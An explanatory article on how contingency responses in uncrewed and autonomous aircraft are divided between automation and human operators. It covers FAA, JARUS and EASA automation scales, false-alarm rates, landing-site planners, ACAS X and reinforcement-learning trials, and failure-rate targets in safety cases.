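# Levels of human involvement in contingency management for autonomous aircraft

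## Contingencies in flight and the levels of human involvement

A contingency in aviation is an event or condition in flight that makes it unsafe or impossible to continue as planned. Examples include an engine failure, a storm that closes the route, and the closure of the destination while the aircraft is on its way. Contingency management means preparing responses to such events, choosing one, and carrying it out. On an airliner, the pilots do most of this work. Drones and uncrewed cargo or passenger aircraft have no pilot aboard, so their designers have to divide the work between automation and people on the ground, and regulators have to judge whether the division is safe. The level of human involvement describes this division. It also matters on crewed aircraft with systems that can take over from the pilot.

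A remote pilot on the ground is responsible for an aircraft with no pilot aboard, and commands and monitors it over a radio connection called the command and control link. When this connection fails, which is known as lost link, the aircraft receives no commands from the ground and has to fly safely by itself until the connection returns. Lost link is an unusual contingency because the remote pilot can't control how the aircraft responds to it, or to anything else that goes wrong in the meantime.

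### Preparing, deciding and executing

In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, describe contingency management as the ability to plan a set of responses before the flight and, if necessary, during it; to choose one based on the aircraft's state and the level of hazard; and to execute it. A prepared response may be a written procedure for a pilot or an air traffic controller, a change of destination, a new set of waypoints, or only a change of speed, altitude or heading.

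The decision depends on detection, which this list does not include as a separate step. A person or a system has to compare the actual flight with the plan. In one of the simulated systems that Alvarez and colleagues tested, a program constantly compares the energy needed for the rest of the route with the energy left in the battery, and reroutes the aircraft when the battery has too little.

Alvarez and colleagues use "contingency" for the prepared response, while Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, use it for the event. The second sense is more convenient for discussing who responds. They distinguish events that arise inside the aircraft, such as an engine failure, a faulty sensor or lost link, from external ones, such as another aircraft on a collision course or a terrain warning. In either case, the contingency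 management system triggers an alternate plan (e.g. a landing at another airport) or a terminal plan, which ends the flight immediately. The first priority is to limit the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the second is to preserve the aircraft itself as far as the first allows.

Nagarajan and colleagues also separate tactical from strategic responses. A tactical response deals with the immediate situation, as when the aircraft reconfigures itself after an engine failure or flies around a weather front. A strategic response changes the goals of the flight, for instance by dropping one of three deliveries or abandoning the mission. Today's drones typically carry pre-defined, purely tactical procedures for foreseeable events. The remote operator usually makes any changes to the mission, either by uploading a new plan or by picking one from a list. In much of current practice,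 therefore, automation already handles the urgent part of a contingency while a person handles its consequences for the mission.

### One failing battery at five levels

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is 20 minutes from its destination when an ageing battery starts to drain faster than planned, leaving enough charge for 16 minutes of flight. The nearest alternate landing site is 8 minutes behind it. Each minute flown towards the destination uses a minute of charge and adds a minute to the way back, so the aircraft must turn around within 4 minutes. If it waits the full 4 minutes, it will have 12 minutes of charge for a 12-minute flight.

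With a human in the loop, the aircraft does not act on the contingency until a human decides what to do. A warning appears at the remote pilot's station, and the pilot compares the landing sites and commands the turn. If the pilot is busy elsewhere for five minutes, both sites fall out of range, because the aircraft continues towards a destination it cannot reach.

With a human on the loop, the automation responds by itself while a human actively watches and can stop or replace its action. For example, the aircraft turns back toward an alternate, and the new route appears on the remote pilot's screen. A pilot who knows of a better field nearby can redirect the aircraft. If the pilot does nothing, it lands at the alternate.

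Human fallback means that the automation responds until it reaches its limits, and then a human must take over the decision or the controls. Here the aircraft turns back at once, but when it is halfway to the alternate, staff there report that a vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The automation has no other site in its database, so the remote pilot has to find one. This transfer is called a handover, and the pilot takes over with 12 minutes of charge left.

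With a human over the loop, nobody watches the aircraft continuously. The automation calls on a human to handle exceptions, usually for several aircraft (an m:N operation, in which m people are responsible for a larger number N of aircraft). Suppose a second landing site is also within reach. The automation asks the supervisor, who is responsible for ten aircraft, to choose between the two sites. If the supervisor does not answer within 60 seconds, the aircraft flies to the nearer one.

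Under full autonomy, the automation handles the entire contingency, and no human can or needs to intervene. The aircraft turns back, detects that the pad is blocked, and selects open ground where it can land without endangering anyone. The operator learns of the diversion but cannot change it.

### The FAA's categories

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), draws fewer distinctions. Its *Urban Air Mobility Concept of Operations 2.0* (2023), a blueprint for air taxi traffic in and around cities, contains three categories:

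- Human within the loop: the human is always in direct control of the automated systems.
- Human on the loop: the human supervises the systems, actively monitors them, and can take full control when necessary or when they wish to.
- Human over the loop: the human monitors only passively. The automation informs the human if action is necessary, and which action, and involves them for exceptions that it cannot resolve or when its rules call for escalation.

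NASA also uses the phrase "human over the loop" in its description of air taxi traffic at medium density, where it expects advanced automation to be largely of this kind. The FAA's definition fits two different jobs. In one, a pilot with a single aircraft may attend to other things until the automation reaches its limits, and then has to work out what is happening and perhaps fly by hand. In the other, a supervisor with many aircraft has to work out which of them needs help and choose a response while the rest fly on. The pilot is vulnerable to surprise and lack of practice, while the supervisor is vulnerable to several aircraft needing help at once. A remedy for one does not necessarily help the other, which is a good reason to keep human fallback and human over the loop as separate categories.

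The 2023 categories also do not include full autonomy, since even the most automated one keeps a human available for cases that the automation cannot resolve. The definitions do not specify what the aircraft does if that human fails to respond. The FAA describes the blueprint as iterative and has announced future editions, which may fill these gaps.

The FAA has since published a broader classification for all types of aircraft. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation by three criteria: whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot must monitor it, and whether the pilot can perform the task. Assistive automation only helps the pilot. Supervised automation performs the task, but the pilot must monitor it and be able to step in. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot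 performs the task when it does not. Autonomous automation gives the pilot no means of performing the task, so it must respond appropriately in every possible operating condition.

This adds the missing category for full autonomy, but "alternative" still covers both the pilot who takes over a single aircraft and the supervisor of a fleet. The criteria cover only whether a pilot can act, while a safety assessment must also consider what happens when the pilot could have acted and did not.

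### What happens if the human does nothing?

When all goes well, the five designs are hard to tell apart from outside. In the battery example, an aircraft with an attentive pilot in the loop and a fully autonomous aircraft can both reach the same alternate. The designs behave differently when the human does not respond, which need not be due to negligence. Nagarajan and colleagues list several ordinary causes: the link to the aircraft may be unreliable, the operator may lack an accurate picture of the aircraft's surroundings, or the operator may be too busy to compare the available options in time.

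The most useful thing to know about any design is therefore its default action, which is what the aircraft does if the human does nothing.

| Level | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Automation or human | Human | Human, or automation on the human's command | The planned flight continues |
| Human on the loop | Automation, with a human watching | Automation, unless the human overrules it | Automation, unless the human takes over | The automation completes its own response |
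| Human fallback | Automation within its limits | Automation within its limits, then human | Automation, then human or automation on the human's command | Within the limits, the automation's response; beyond them, a last-resort action, if the designer has provided one |
| Human over the loop | Automation | Automation, with a human for exceptions | Automation | A preset action follows when the time for an answer runs out |
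| Full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | The automation completes its response; human silence changes nothing |

With a human in the loop, the default is to continue as planned. This may be harmless for an hour if a distant destination has closed, but disastrous within minutes if the battery is failing. Human fallback is the only level that may have no default. If the automation reaches its limits and the human does not respond, no one is managing the contingency unless someone decided beforehand what the aircraft does next.

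A default action need not be safe or gentle, and whether it is acceptable depends on the place. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a concept for drone deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which the drone responds to an abnormal condition by returning home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashing into the sea to protect the workers and turbines. A deliberate crash would be unacceptable for a drone carrying relief goods into a disaster area, because the operator does not know of a safe place to bring it down and later supply flights may depend on the drone.

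Default actions also raise a question of authority, because people choose them before the flight, without knowledge of the actual emergency. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards organisation ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues examine this question under US rules. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, only the pilot in command may decide to deviate from the regulations. A preset response might require such a deviation, such as entering airspace without clearance. Blanks and colleagues suggest that the operator (the organisation that conducts the flight) could write such responses into the procedures that the regulator approves, and so exercise its authority in advance. They leave open whether a pilot in command can also make the decision in advance, by configuring the aircraft's response.

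They are clearer on accountability. In their view, it can logically rest only with a human or a human organisation, even where the automation has the authority to act. "No human involvement" therefore describes only what happens during the contingency, not who is accountable for the outcome.

### A level belongs to a function and a contingency

In its 2025 framework, the FAA starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks rather than the aircraft as a whole, and it warns that broad terms like "autonomous aircraft" do not help define requirements. Even a task such as navigation may be too broad, in which case regulators have to break it down before they can specify what the automation and the pilot must each be able to do.

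An aircraft may avoid collisions by itself and still leave diversions to a pilot, partly because a diversion allows more time to respond. If two aircraft approach each other head-on, each at 100 knots, they cover the last nautical mile between them in 18 seconds, which leaves a remote pilot little time to notice, decide and send a command over a radio link. If the destination airport closes, the pilot may have half an hour to respond. The choice of another airport can also depend on information that a person has and the automation does not, such as where the cargo is needed most.

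The level of human involvement can also change for the same function. A remote pilot may decide on every weather diversion, but any diversion after a lost link has to happen without that pilot. If the battery in the earlier example fails while the link is down, the pilot cannot intervene, even in a design with a human in the loop, and the response depends on the procedure already on board. Any aircraft that depends on a remote pilot therefore needs at least some responses that work without one.

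The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has had to deal with this overlap in its definitions. In a working paper for its panel on remotely piloted aircraft, ICAO (2017) cites its own manual, which defines an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight" and an autonomous operation as one during which a remotely piloted aircraft operates without such intervention. A drone that flies home after lost link seems to perform an autonomous operation without being an autonomous aircraft. ICAO (2017) sought clearer definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", partly to confirm that lost link remained within the panel's remit.

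Mixing levels of human involvement has drawbacks. The FAA cautions that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. Automation that reduces the pilot's workload in normal flight may increase it when something fails.

### Other scales in use

Aviation has no standard terminology for automation, as the FAA acknowledges, and the same words can mean different things. Blanks and colleagues call a human who monitors the automation and can guide it "over-the-loop", which is close to what the FAA means by "on the loop". Three other scales come up often, and each measures something different.

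The first comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities that drafts common recommendations for drones. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, assess the automation of individual functions, along with the roles of manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of the document, illustrates it with the control of airspeed:

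- Level 0 (manual operation): the pilot works the throttle without any measurement of airspeed.
- Level 1 (assisted operation): the system displays the airspeed and its limits, and the pilot adjusts the throttle.
- Level 2 (task reduction): the pilot commands an airspeed and the machine sets the throttle.
- Level 3 (supervised automation): the machine chooses the airspeed under the pilot's supervision.
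- Level 4 (manage by exception): the machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot only if it breaches predefined limits.
- Level 5 (full automation): nobody expects the pilot to monitor or intervene at any stage of the flight.

A JARUS level applies only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designer built the function. The level does not measure safety, and JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) treats it as one dimension of the problem, alongside the risk of the operation and the resilience of hardware and software.

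The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale, for artificial intelligence only, that measures how a human and an AI-based system share decisions and authority. Level 1 covers applications that enhance human capabilities. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which ranges from systems that follow human direction to systems that also make some decisions under human supervision. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human has either limited authority after an alert or no authority. The FAA, however, advises against the word "teaming" because it treats a tool as a person and can mislead pilots about the tool's capabilities.

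EASA's current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, covers Levels 1 and 2, and the agency is basing its rulemaking on that paper. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, addresses the same two levels, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to extend the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. The existing guidance does not cover an AI-based system that needs a human only as a fallback, or not at all, which would belong to Level 3. The EASA scale also does not cover a simple timer that sends a drone home 30 seconds after the link drops, although the timer acts without any human.

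ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped to develop, measures a whole system's capability by its independence from humans, the complexity of its mission, and the difficulty of its environment. Nagarajan and colleagues use mission complexity and environmental difficulty to choose their cases, which range from tightly coordinated wind farm deliveries to relief flights over unmapped terrain. ALFUS is more informative about how demanding a flight is than about how a particular contingency is handled, because a drone with a high score may still wait for a pilot's decision when its battery fails.

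The scales that describe the division of work correspond roughly as follows. ALFUS is omitted because its scores combine that division with task difficulty.

| Level | FAA 2023 | FAA 2025 | JARUS | EASA (AI only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Within the loop | Assistive | 0 to 2 | 1 and part of 2 |
| Human on the loop | On the loop | Supervised | 3 | Part of 2 |
| Human fallback | Over the loop | Alternative | 4 | 3 |
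| Human over the loop | Over the loop | Alternative | 4 | 3 |
| Full autonomy | No category | Autonomous | 5 | 3 |

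## How an automated system detects a problem, chooses a response and flies it

A contingency management system monitors the aircraft and its surroundings, diagnoses what has gone wrong, lists the responses that are still feasible, chooses one, flies it, and checks that it is working. Automation can perform all of these steps or only some. *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* (Frost, Goebel and Celaya) describes a framework from human factors research that sets a separate level of automation for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. With a human in the loop, for example, automation may acquire and analyse the information but leave the selection to a pilot.

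### From the first warning to the final check

Monitoring covers the aircraft's health and external hazards such as weather, other traffic or a closed landing pad. The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit, such as a battery charge of 20% or 30 seconds without a radio signal. Prognostics, a more ambitious approach, estimates how long a component will continue to work. Frost and colleagues explain that engineers model the component's physics and how damage spreads through it, define an end-of-life threshold, and project the damage forward to that threshold. For a battery, such an estimate can trigger a diversion while several landing sites are still within reach.

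Diagnosis has to establish what the aircraft can still do. Gregory, Acheson and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Contingency Management for Urban Air Mobility*, propose an architecture for autonomous air taxis with three main components. The first assesses the vehicle's capability from models and measurements, the second predicts its future capability, and the third decides whether to complete or change the mission, given the weather and traffic. The cause of a fault often matters less than its consequences. A jammed motor and a failed motor controller may call for the same response if both leave the aircraft able to fly for ten minutes but unable to hover. Research on choosing a response often assumes that the problem has already been detected and diagnosed. For instance, Nagarajan and colleagues' review of emergency landing methods does not cover detecting an engine failure.

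For the planning steps, they divide the work between mission management and contingency management. Mission management has four functions:

- Task planning: which jobs the aircraft should do.
- Route planning: which places it should visit, and in what order.
- Trajectory planning: how to turn the route into a path that the aircraft can actually fly.
- System automation: how to set the flaps, the payload equipment and the flight modes.

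Contingency management deals with internal faults and external events. External events include bad weather, airspace closures, conflicting traffic, a sudden rise in the risk to people below (e.g. a traffic jam under the flight path), and changes to the mission, such as a blocked destination.

Tactical responses mainly need a new trajectory and perhaps a new configuration. Strategic responses change the goals of the flight, so they go back to task planning, where Nagarajan and colleagues find the largest gap. Most research on single drones assumes that every task is essential unless a contingency prevents it, and the predefined tactical procedures on most of today's drones do not consider mission goals. Nagarajan and colleagues propose a system that would generate several plans, rank them and execute the best one. If two plans achieve all the goals but only one keeps an alternate landing site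 within reach, that plan would rank higher. The system has not yet flown, so a person on the ground still makes strategic decisions.

Flying the response can be difficult because the fault that triggered it may also affect the controls. Gregory and colleagues combine a conventional controller with an adaptive one, which compensates for changes in how the aircraft behaves, and distribute the commands to get as much control as the remaining hardware allows. They aim to keep the aircraft flying whenever that is physically possible.

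In the last step, the system compares the outcome with its prediction and chooses again if they differ. A glide may turn out steeper than calculated, or another aircraft may turn the same way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), reports that open-loop methods, which commit to a plan based on one prediction, do poorly in highly uncertain conditions, and that closed-loop methods do better because they allow for new information along the way.

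### Why most alarms about a rare fault are false

Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs on 1 flight in 10,000. The monitor catches 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 flights without a fault. Over a million flights, the approximate numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The monitor rarely flags a healthy flight, but there are so many healthy flights that most alarms are still false.

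Catching more faults hardly changes this ratio, since even if a monitor caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At 1 false alarm per 10,000 healthy flights, about half of all alarms would be real. Designers can also require two monitors to agree. If their errors were independent, a million flights would produce about 98 real alarms and one false alarm, but the pair would miss two faults instead of one. In practice, two monitors may share a sensor or a power supply, and one bad reading can then trigger both.

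For an operator with 1,000 flights a day, the original monitor produces about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every ten days. A remote pilot who has to approve each response has good reason to check an alarm before diverting the aircraft, but a real emergency may not leave time for that. If the automation diverts by itself and the pilot can cancel, the pilot sees about ten unnecessary diversions for each necessary one and may start to ignore the alerts. Airline pilots have had a related problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns them of an impending collision and recommends a manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues note that its nuisance alerts have become more frequent as traffic density has risen, and that they can distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system.

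An automated system may still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If there is a 9% chance that the fault is real, a response is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than about ten times the harm an unnecessary response would cause. A precautionary landing at a nearby airfield easily meets this condition if the suspected fault is an engine fire, but deliberately ditching the aircraft may not. It therefore makes sense to begin with a low-risk, reversible response, such as a turn towards the alternate, while the system collects more evidence.

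### Choosing by fixed rules

Designers can automate the choice of response in four main ways. Experts can write fixed rules in advance, or a program can search for a solution during the emergency. A computer can work out the best action for every situation before the flight, or a program can learn by trial and error in a simulator.

Contingency management systems now normally follow fixed rules. Gregory and colleagues described contingency management in 2021 as highly prescribed and rule-based, and Nagarajan and colleagues found much the same in 2026. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the system starts a procedure, such as an automatic landing when power runs low. A remote pilot can learn the rules beforehand, and engineers can test them one at a time.

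However, a rule that the operator can predict can still surprise other airspace users. One published lost-link procedure has the drone climb, or return to the last waypoint where the link worked, to regain the signal. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that other airspace users may not know the drone has lost its link, and so may not expect the manoeuvre.

TCAS chooses its advisories by fixed rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines at constant speed. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Within that direction, it recommends the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves the required separation. According to earlier simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision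 by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and respond to its advisories.

Real encounters require many additional rules, such as when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. These rules interact, so changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis before approval. A rule-based contingency manager for battery faults, weather, traffic and closed landing sites would have the same problem, probably with more combinations to check.

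### Searching for a reachable landing site

A search-based planner computes the response during the emergency from the aircraft's actual position, altitude and wind. Engine failure is the most common application, because a gliding aircraft keeps losing altitude and can reach fewer runways as it descends. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents such a planner for crowded airspace and tests it in simulation on a single-engine Cessna 182 around Washington, D.C.

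The planner first ranks six airports, giving the most weight to how much height the aircraft has to spare for the distance. Smaller weights favour a headwind and long, wide runways, and count against military fields and airports with commercial traffic. The planner then builds a path to the best site step by step. From the current state, it tries a set of manoeuvres, estimates a penalty for the state each would lead to, and continues from the most promising one. The penalty reflects time in busy air corridors, remaining distance, descent angle and alignment with the runway. A second version also includes the population density beneath the aircraft.

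Tekaslan and Atkins used Dubins paths, simple routes made of straight segments and turns, as a benchmark and fallback. Across 1,000 simulated engine failures, the search found no path within its limit in 18 cases and the Dubins method failed in 7, but they never both failed in the same case. Both produced a path in the other 975 cases. The two paths differed clearly in their exposure to other traffic in 716 of these, and the search path had less exposure in 621.

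The search is not always fast enough. Tekaslan and Atkins set a limit of three seconds, about the time the Cessna takes to stabilise its pitch after an engine failure. Runs for the best site averaged 2.9 seconds on a laptop, but the longest took almost 28. Where the two paths differed clearly, the search found a better one within three seconds in 62% of cases, but in only 36% when the planner also considered risk to people on the ground. When the first site failed and the planner had to try others, the average rose to nearly 16 seconds even without the ground risk, and one run took more than four minutes. A practical system would therefore compute the quick Dubins path first and replace it only if the search finishes in time. Alternatively, it could prepare landing paths for points along the route before take-off, as Tekaslan and Atkins also suggest.

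A human would not necessarily respond faster. According to a European report cited by Tekaslan and Atkins, startle can impair pilots' decision-making and use of checklists for up to ten seconds. *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (2017) modelled US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust, and estimated that runways remained within reach for up to 28 seconds after the emergency was apparent. That estimate depends on an assumed glide ratio, but it shows how much a few seconds can matter.

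The same planner can work with or without a human decision. In its fully autonomous mode, the aircraft's flight management system picks the path with the lower risk. In its semi-autonomous mode, the system shows both paths to the pilots or ground operators, who choose one. At about 90 knots, taking ten seconds to choose uses up a quarter of a nautical mile of the glide. This is a small loss at 8,000 feet, but at 1,000 feet it could put a runway out of reach.

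Tekaslan and Atkins also ran 200 of the paths through a more detailed flight simulation in two wind conditions, and the airspeed always stayed within safe bounds. Their planner assumes that at least one site is reachable and that the wind is steady and known, so it relies on an accurate diagnosis. Its map of air traffic comes from past flights and does not include aircraft currently nearby. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the planner and adds real-time coordination with other aircraft.

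### Computing the policy before the flight

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to TCAS, does most of its calculation beforehand to avoid a long search in flight. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted the system in September 2018, and that it improved significantly on TCAS in safety and alert rates in simulated encounters. The family includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for small drones.

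Its developers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. The model has four parts:

- States: the possible situations. For vertical manoeuvres, a state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation.
- Actions: the available advisories, including none.
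- Transition probabilities: how likely each next state is after each action, given that the other aircraft may accelerate unpredictably and the pilot may respond late.
- Rewards: a large penalty for a collision, and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The developers then calculate a value for each action *a* in each state *s*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

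R is the immediate reward or penalty, and P is the probability of reaching the next state s′. The last term is the value of the best action a′ available in that state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards in time.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.01. One step before a possible collision, the aircraft is in a "close" state, where the chance of collision is 20% if it climbs and 40% if it does nothing. Climbing is better, with an expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. One step earlier, if waiting has a 30% chance of leading to the close state, its expected penalty is 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063. If climbing at that point reduces the chance to 5%, its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.02,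 so the system should issue the advisory. If waiting had only a 3% chance of leading to the close state, its expected penalty would be about 0.006, less than the penalty for the advisory alone, and the system should not issue one. The same calculation thus balances collision risk against nuisance alerts, whereas TCAS relies on hand-written thresholds to do so.

The aircraft carries the results in a table. Its sensors do not give an exact state in flight, so ACAS X weights the table's values by the probability of each possible state and selects the action with the best average. Katz and colleagues note that, in a simplified version of this policy, when an intruder is at almost the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher. They also note that the policy issues no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can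 prevent it.

The transition probabilities in this calculation include the pilot's delay. For an aircraft that executes its own advisories, a designer could assume a shorter delay when computing the table, and the aircraft could then wait longer before intervening. A designer who changes the level of human involvement should therefore also recompute the policy.

The method works for collision avoidance partly because a few variables describe the problem. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes how the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu uses seven variables to choose among five advisories (weak or strong turns to either side, or none). If each variable is divided into ten steps, seven variables give ten million states and ten variables give ten billion. Choosing a diversion depends on the battery, wind, weather and dozens of landing sites, which give far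 too many states for a lookup table.

### Learning a policy in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards and penalties that follow. Deep reinforcement learning stores the resulting policy in a neural network, which can handle many more variables than a table. In a 2024 simulation study, Alvarez and colleagues compared this approach with fixed rules.

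The simulator modelled a network of 29 air taxi landing sites, or vertiports, in New York City, with up to 100 aircraft in the air at once. It included wind, no-fly zones, densely populated areas, ageing batteries that could drain unexpectedly, and regions of degraded navigation. The researchers call the last hazard "loss of control", meaning that an aircraft can no longer reach its next waypoint within an acceptable margin.

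Their rule-based program, or agent, follows six steps:

1. Estimate how long the aircraft can still fly and how long the rest of the route will take.
2. Reroute if the route needs more energy than the aircraft has.
3. Reroute if there is a hazard on the path.
4. Reroute if a hazard at the destination would prevent a landing.
5. Use the network of flight corridors for the new route if the aircraft can sustain flight and a path without a hazard exists.
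6. Otherwise fly straight to the closest vertiport whose direct path avoids the hazard or has the lowest total risk.

The two learned agents, SACD-A and D2MAV-A, use different training algorithms. Both take in about 130 numbers, including the remaining energy, the wind, the hazard level at 20 points around the aircraft, and the distance, bearing and hazard level of every vertiport. They can turn the aircraft by one or five degrees, make no change, or return it to its planned route. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination, 0.5 for reaching another vertiport, and -2 for running out of energy. Returning to the departure point brings a penalty if the aircraft could have flown safely to its destination.

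*Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden, 2023) describes an earlier version of the simulator, in which the agent could also land immediately wherever it was. The 2024 list of actions omits this option, so the later results cover diversions to prepared sites but not emergency landings elsewhere. Following a principle from run-time assurance, the 2023 paper favours a small set of highly assured manoeuvres, so that even if the learned agent chooses poorly, the aircraft flies a manoeuvre that engineers have checked.

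Training proceeded through increasingly difficult tasks. The agents first learned to reach the destination, then to divert when energy was low, then to avoid hazard regions, and then to deal with wind and population density. They accumulated more than 266 million simulated flight hours, about three and a half times what the world's jets now fly in a year. The evaluation covered 100 simulated days for each agent:

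| Agent | Aircraft that reached a vertiport | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| SACD-A (learned) | 95.2% | ±1.08 |
| D2MAV-A (learned) | 91.6% | ±1.29 |
| Rule-based | 76.1% | ±6.07 |
| None | 46.2% | Not given |

In a harder test with less energy on board, the learned agents performed similarly, although more aircraft ran out of energy.

Most of the large gap between the learned and rule-based agents comes from one hazard. Under the rule-based agent, 21.8% of aircraft lost control, about nine-tenths of its failures, compared with 0.07% under SACD-A. The researchers had placed a fixed region of poor navigation where most of the traffic would normally pass, and the rule-based agent accepted routes below a set level of risk. With a stricter limit, its routes became longer and more aircraft ran out of energy. SACD-A was therefore much better at flying around this region than one particular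 set of rules, but the results are weaker evidence of how it would compare with a better rule-based system or a search-based planner, or how it would handle several hazards at once. Alvarez and colleagues planned to improve the rule-based agent and to add moving and multiple hazards. The smaller variation in the learned agents' results shows only that they performed consistently in the simulator where they were trained, though the researchers read it as a sign of a better understanding of uncertainty.

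When the researchers introduced the loss-of-control regions during training, the agent at one point began to prioritize further reducing the share of aircraft that ran out of energy over avoiding those regions. The researchers describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned while learning a new objective. To reduce it, they doubled the stored experience available for training from four to eight million simulation steps. Some of the final flight tracks were also so odd that the researchers doubted they would be suitable in real operations. A remote pilot might well mistake such a track for a malfunction and intervene.

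Verification is the main obstacle to using such an agent. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to assure learned agents to the level safety-critical aviation requires, and they call for rigorous checks of both the simulator and the agent. An agent can perform well in simulation by exploiting conditions that do not hold in real flight, and more tests in the same simulator would not reveal this. They present ACAS X as a precedent for machine learning in safety-critical systems, but the comparison is limited because the ACAS X table comes from a fully specified model and engineers can look up its value for any state. Alvarez and colleagues also report that when the FAA's TCAS office tried neural networks for the same task, the networks did not achieve the same balance of safety and alerts as the published standards.

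Researchers have made some progress on checking networks for smaller problems. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies model checking, a systematic analysis of the states a system can reach, to networks loosely modelled on the vertical logic of ACAS X. A contingency agent with some 130 inputs is a much larger problem. In 2025, Katz and colleagues still described deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance as often brittle and in need of careful tuning. Researchers have continued to use the D2MAV-A design, for example in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but that work deals with noise and separation between aircraft in normal traffic, not with failures on board.

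## When a safety case may count on a human response

An automated contingency manager does not have to handle every failure if a human reliably handles the rest. Designers have to justify this reliance in the safety case, the argument and evidence that an aircraft is safe enough for its intended use. Crew credit is the assumption that a human will respond correctly and in time, which lowers the assessed risk of a failure. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety assurance for avionics currently relies on transferring authority from an automated function to a human. With less human involvement, designers can claim less crew credit, so the automation has to do more by itself.

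### Failure conditions and target rates

Engineers begin a safety assessment with the aircraft's functions rather than its parts. They ask what would happen if the aircraft lost a function, such as thrust or navigation, or if the function operated at the wrong moment. Each answer describes a failure condition. The more severe its effects on the aircraft and the people aboard, the rarer it has to be. US and European guidance for large aeroplanes uses roughly these classes:

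| Class | Effect on the flight | Effect on the crew | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious injury or death of a few occupants | Too much work or distress to perform tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
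| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure, also written 1e-9, comes from a rough calculation. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The target applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A low calculated rate is also not sufficient, because no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

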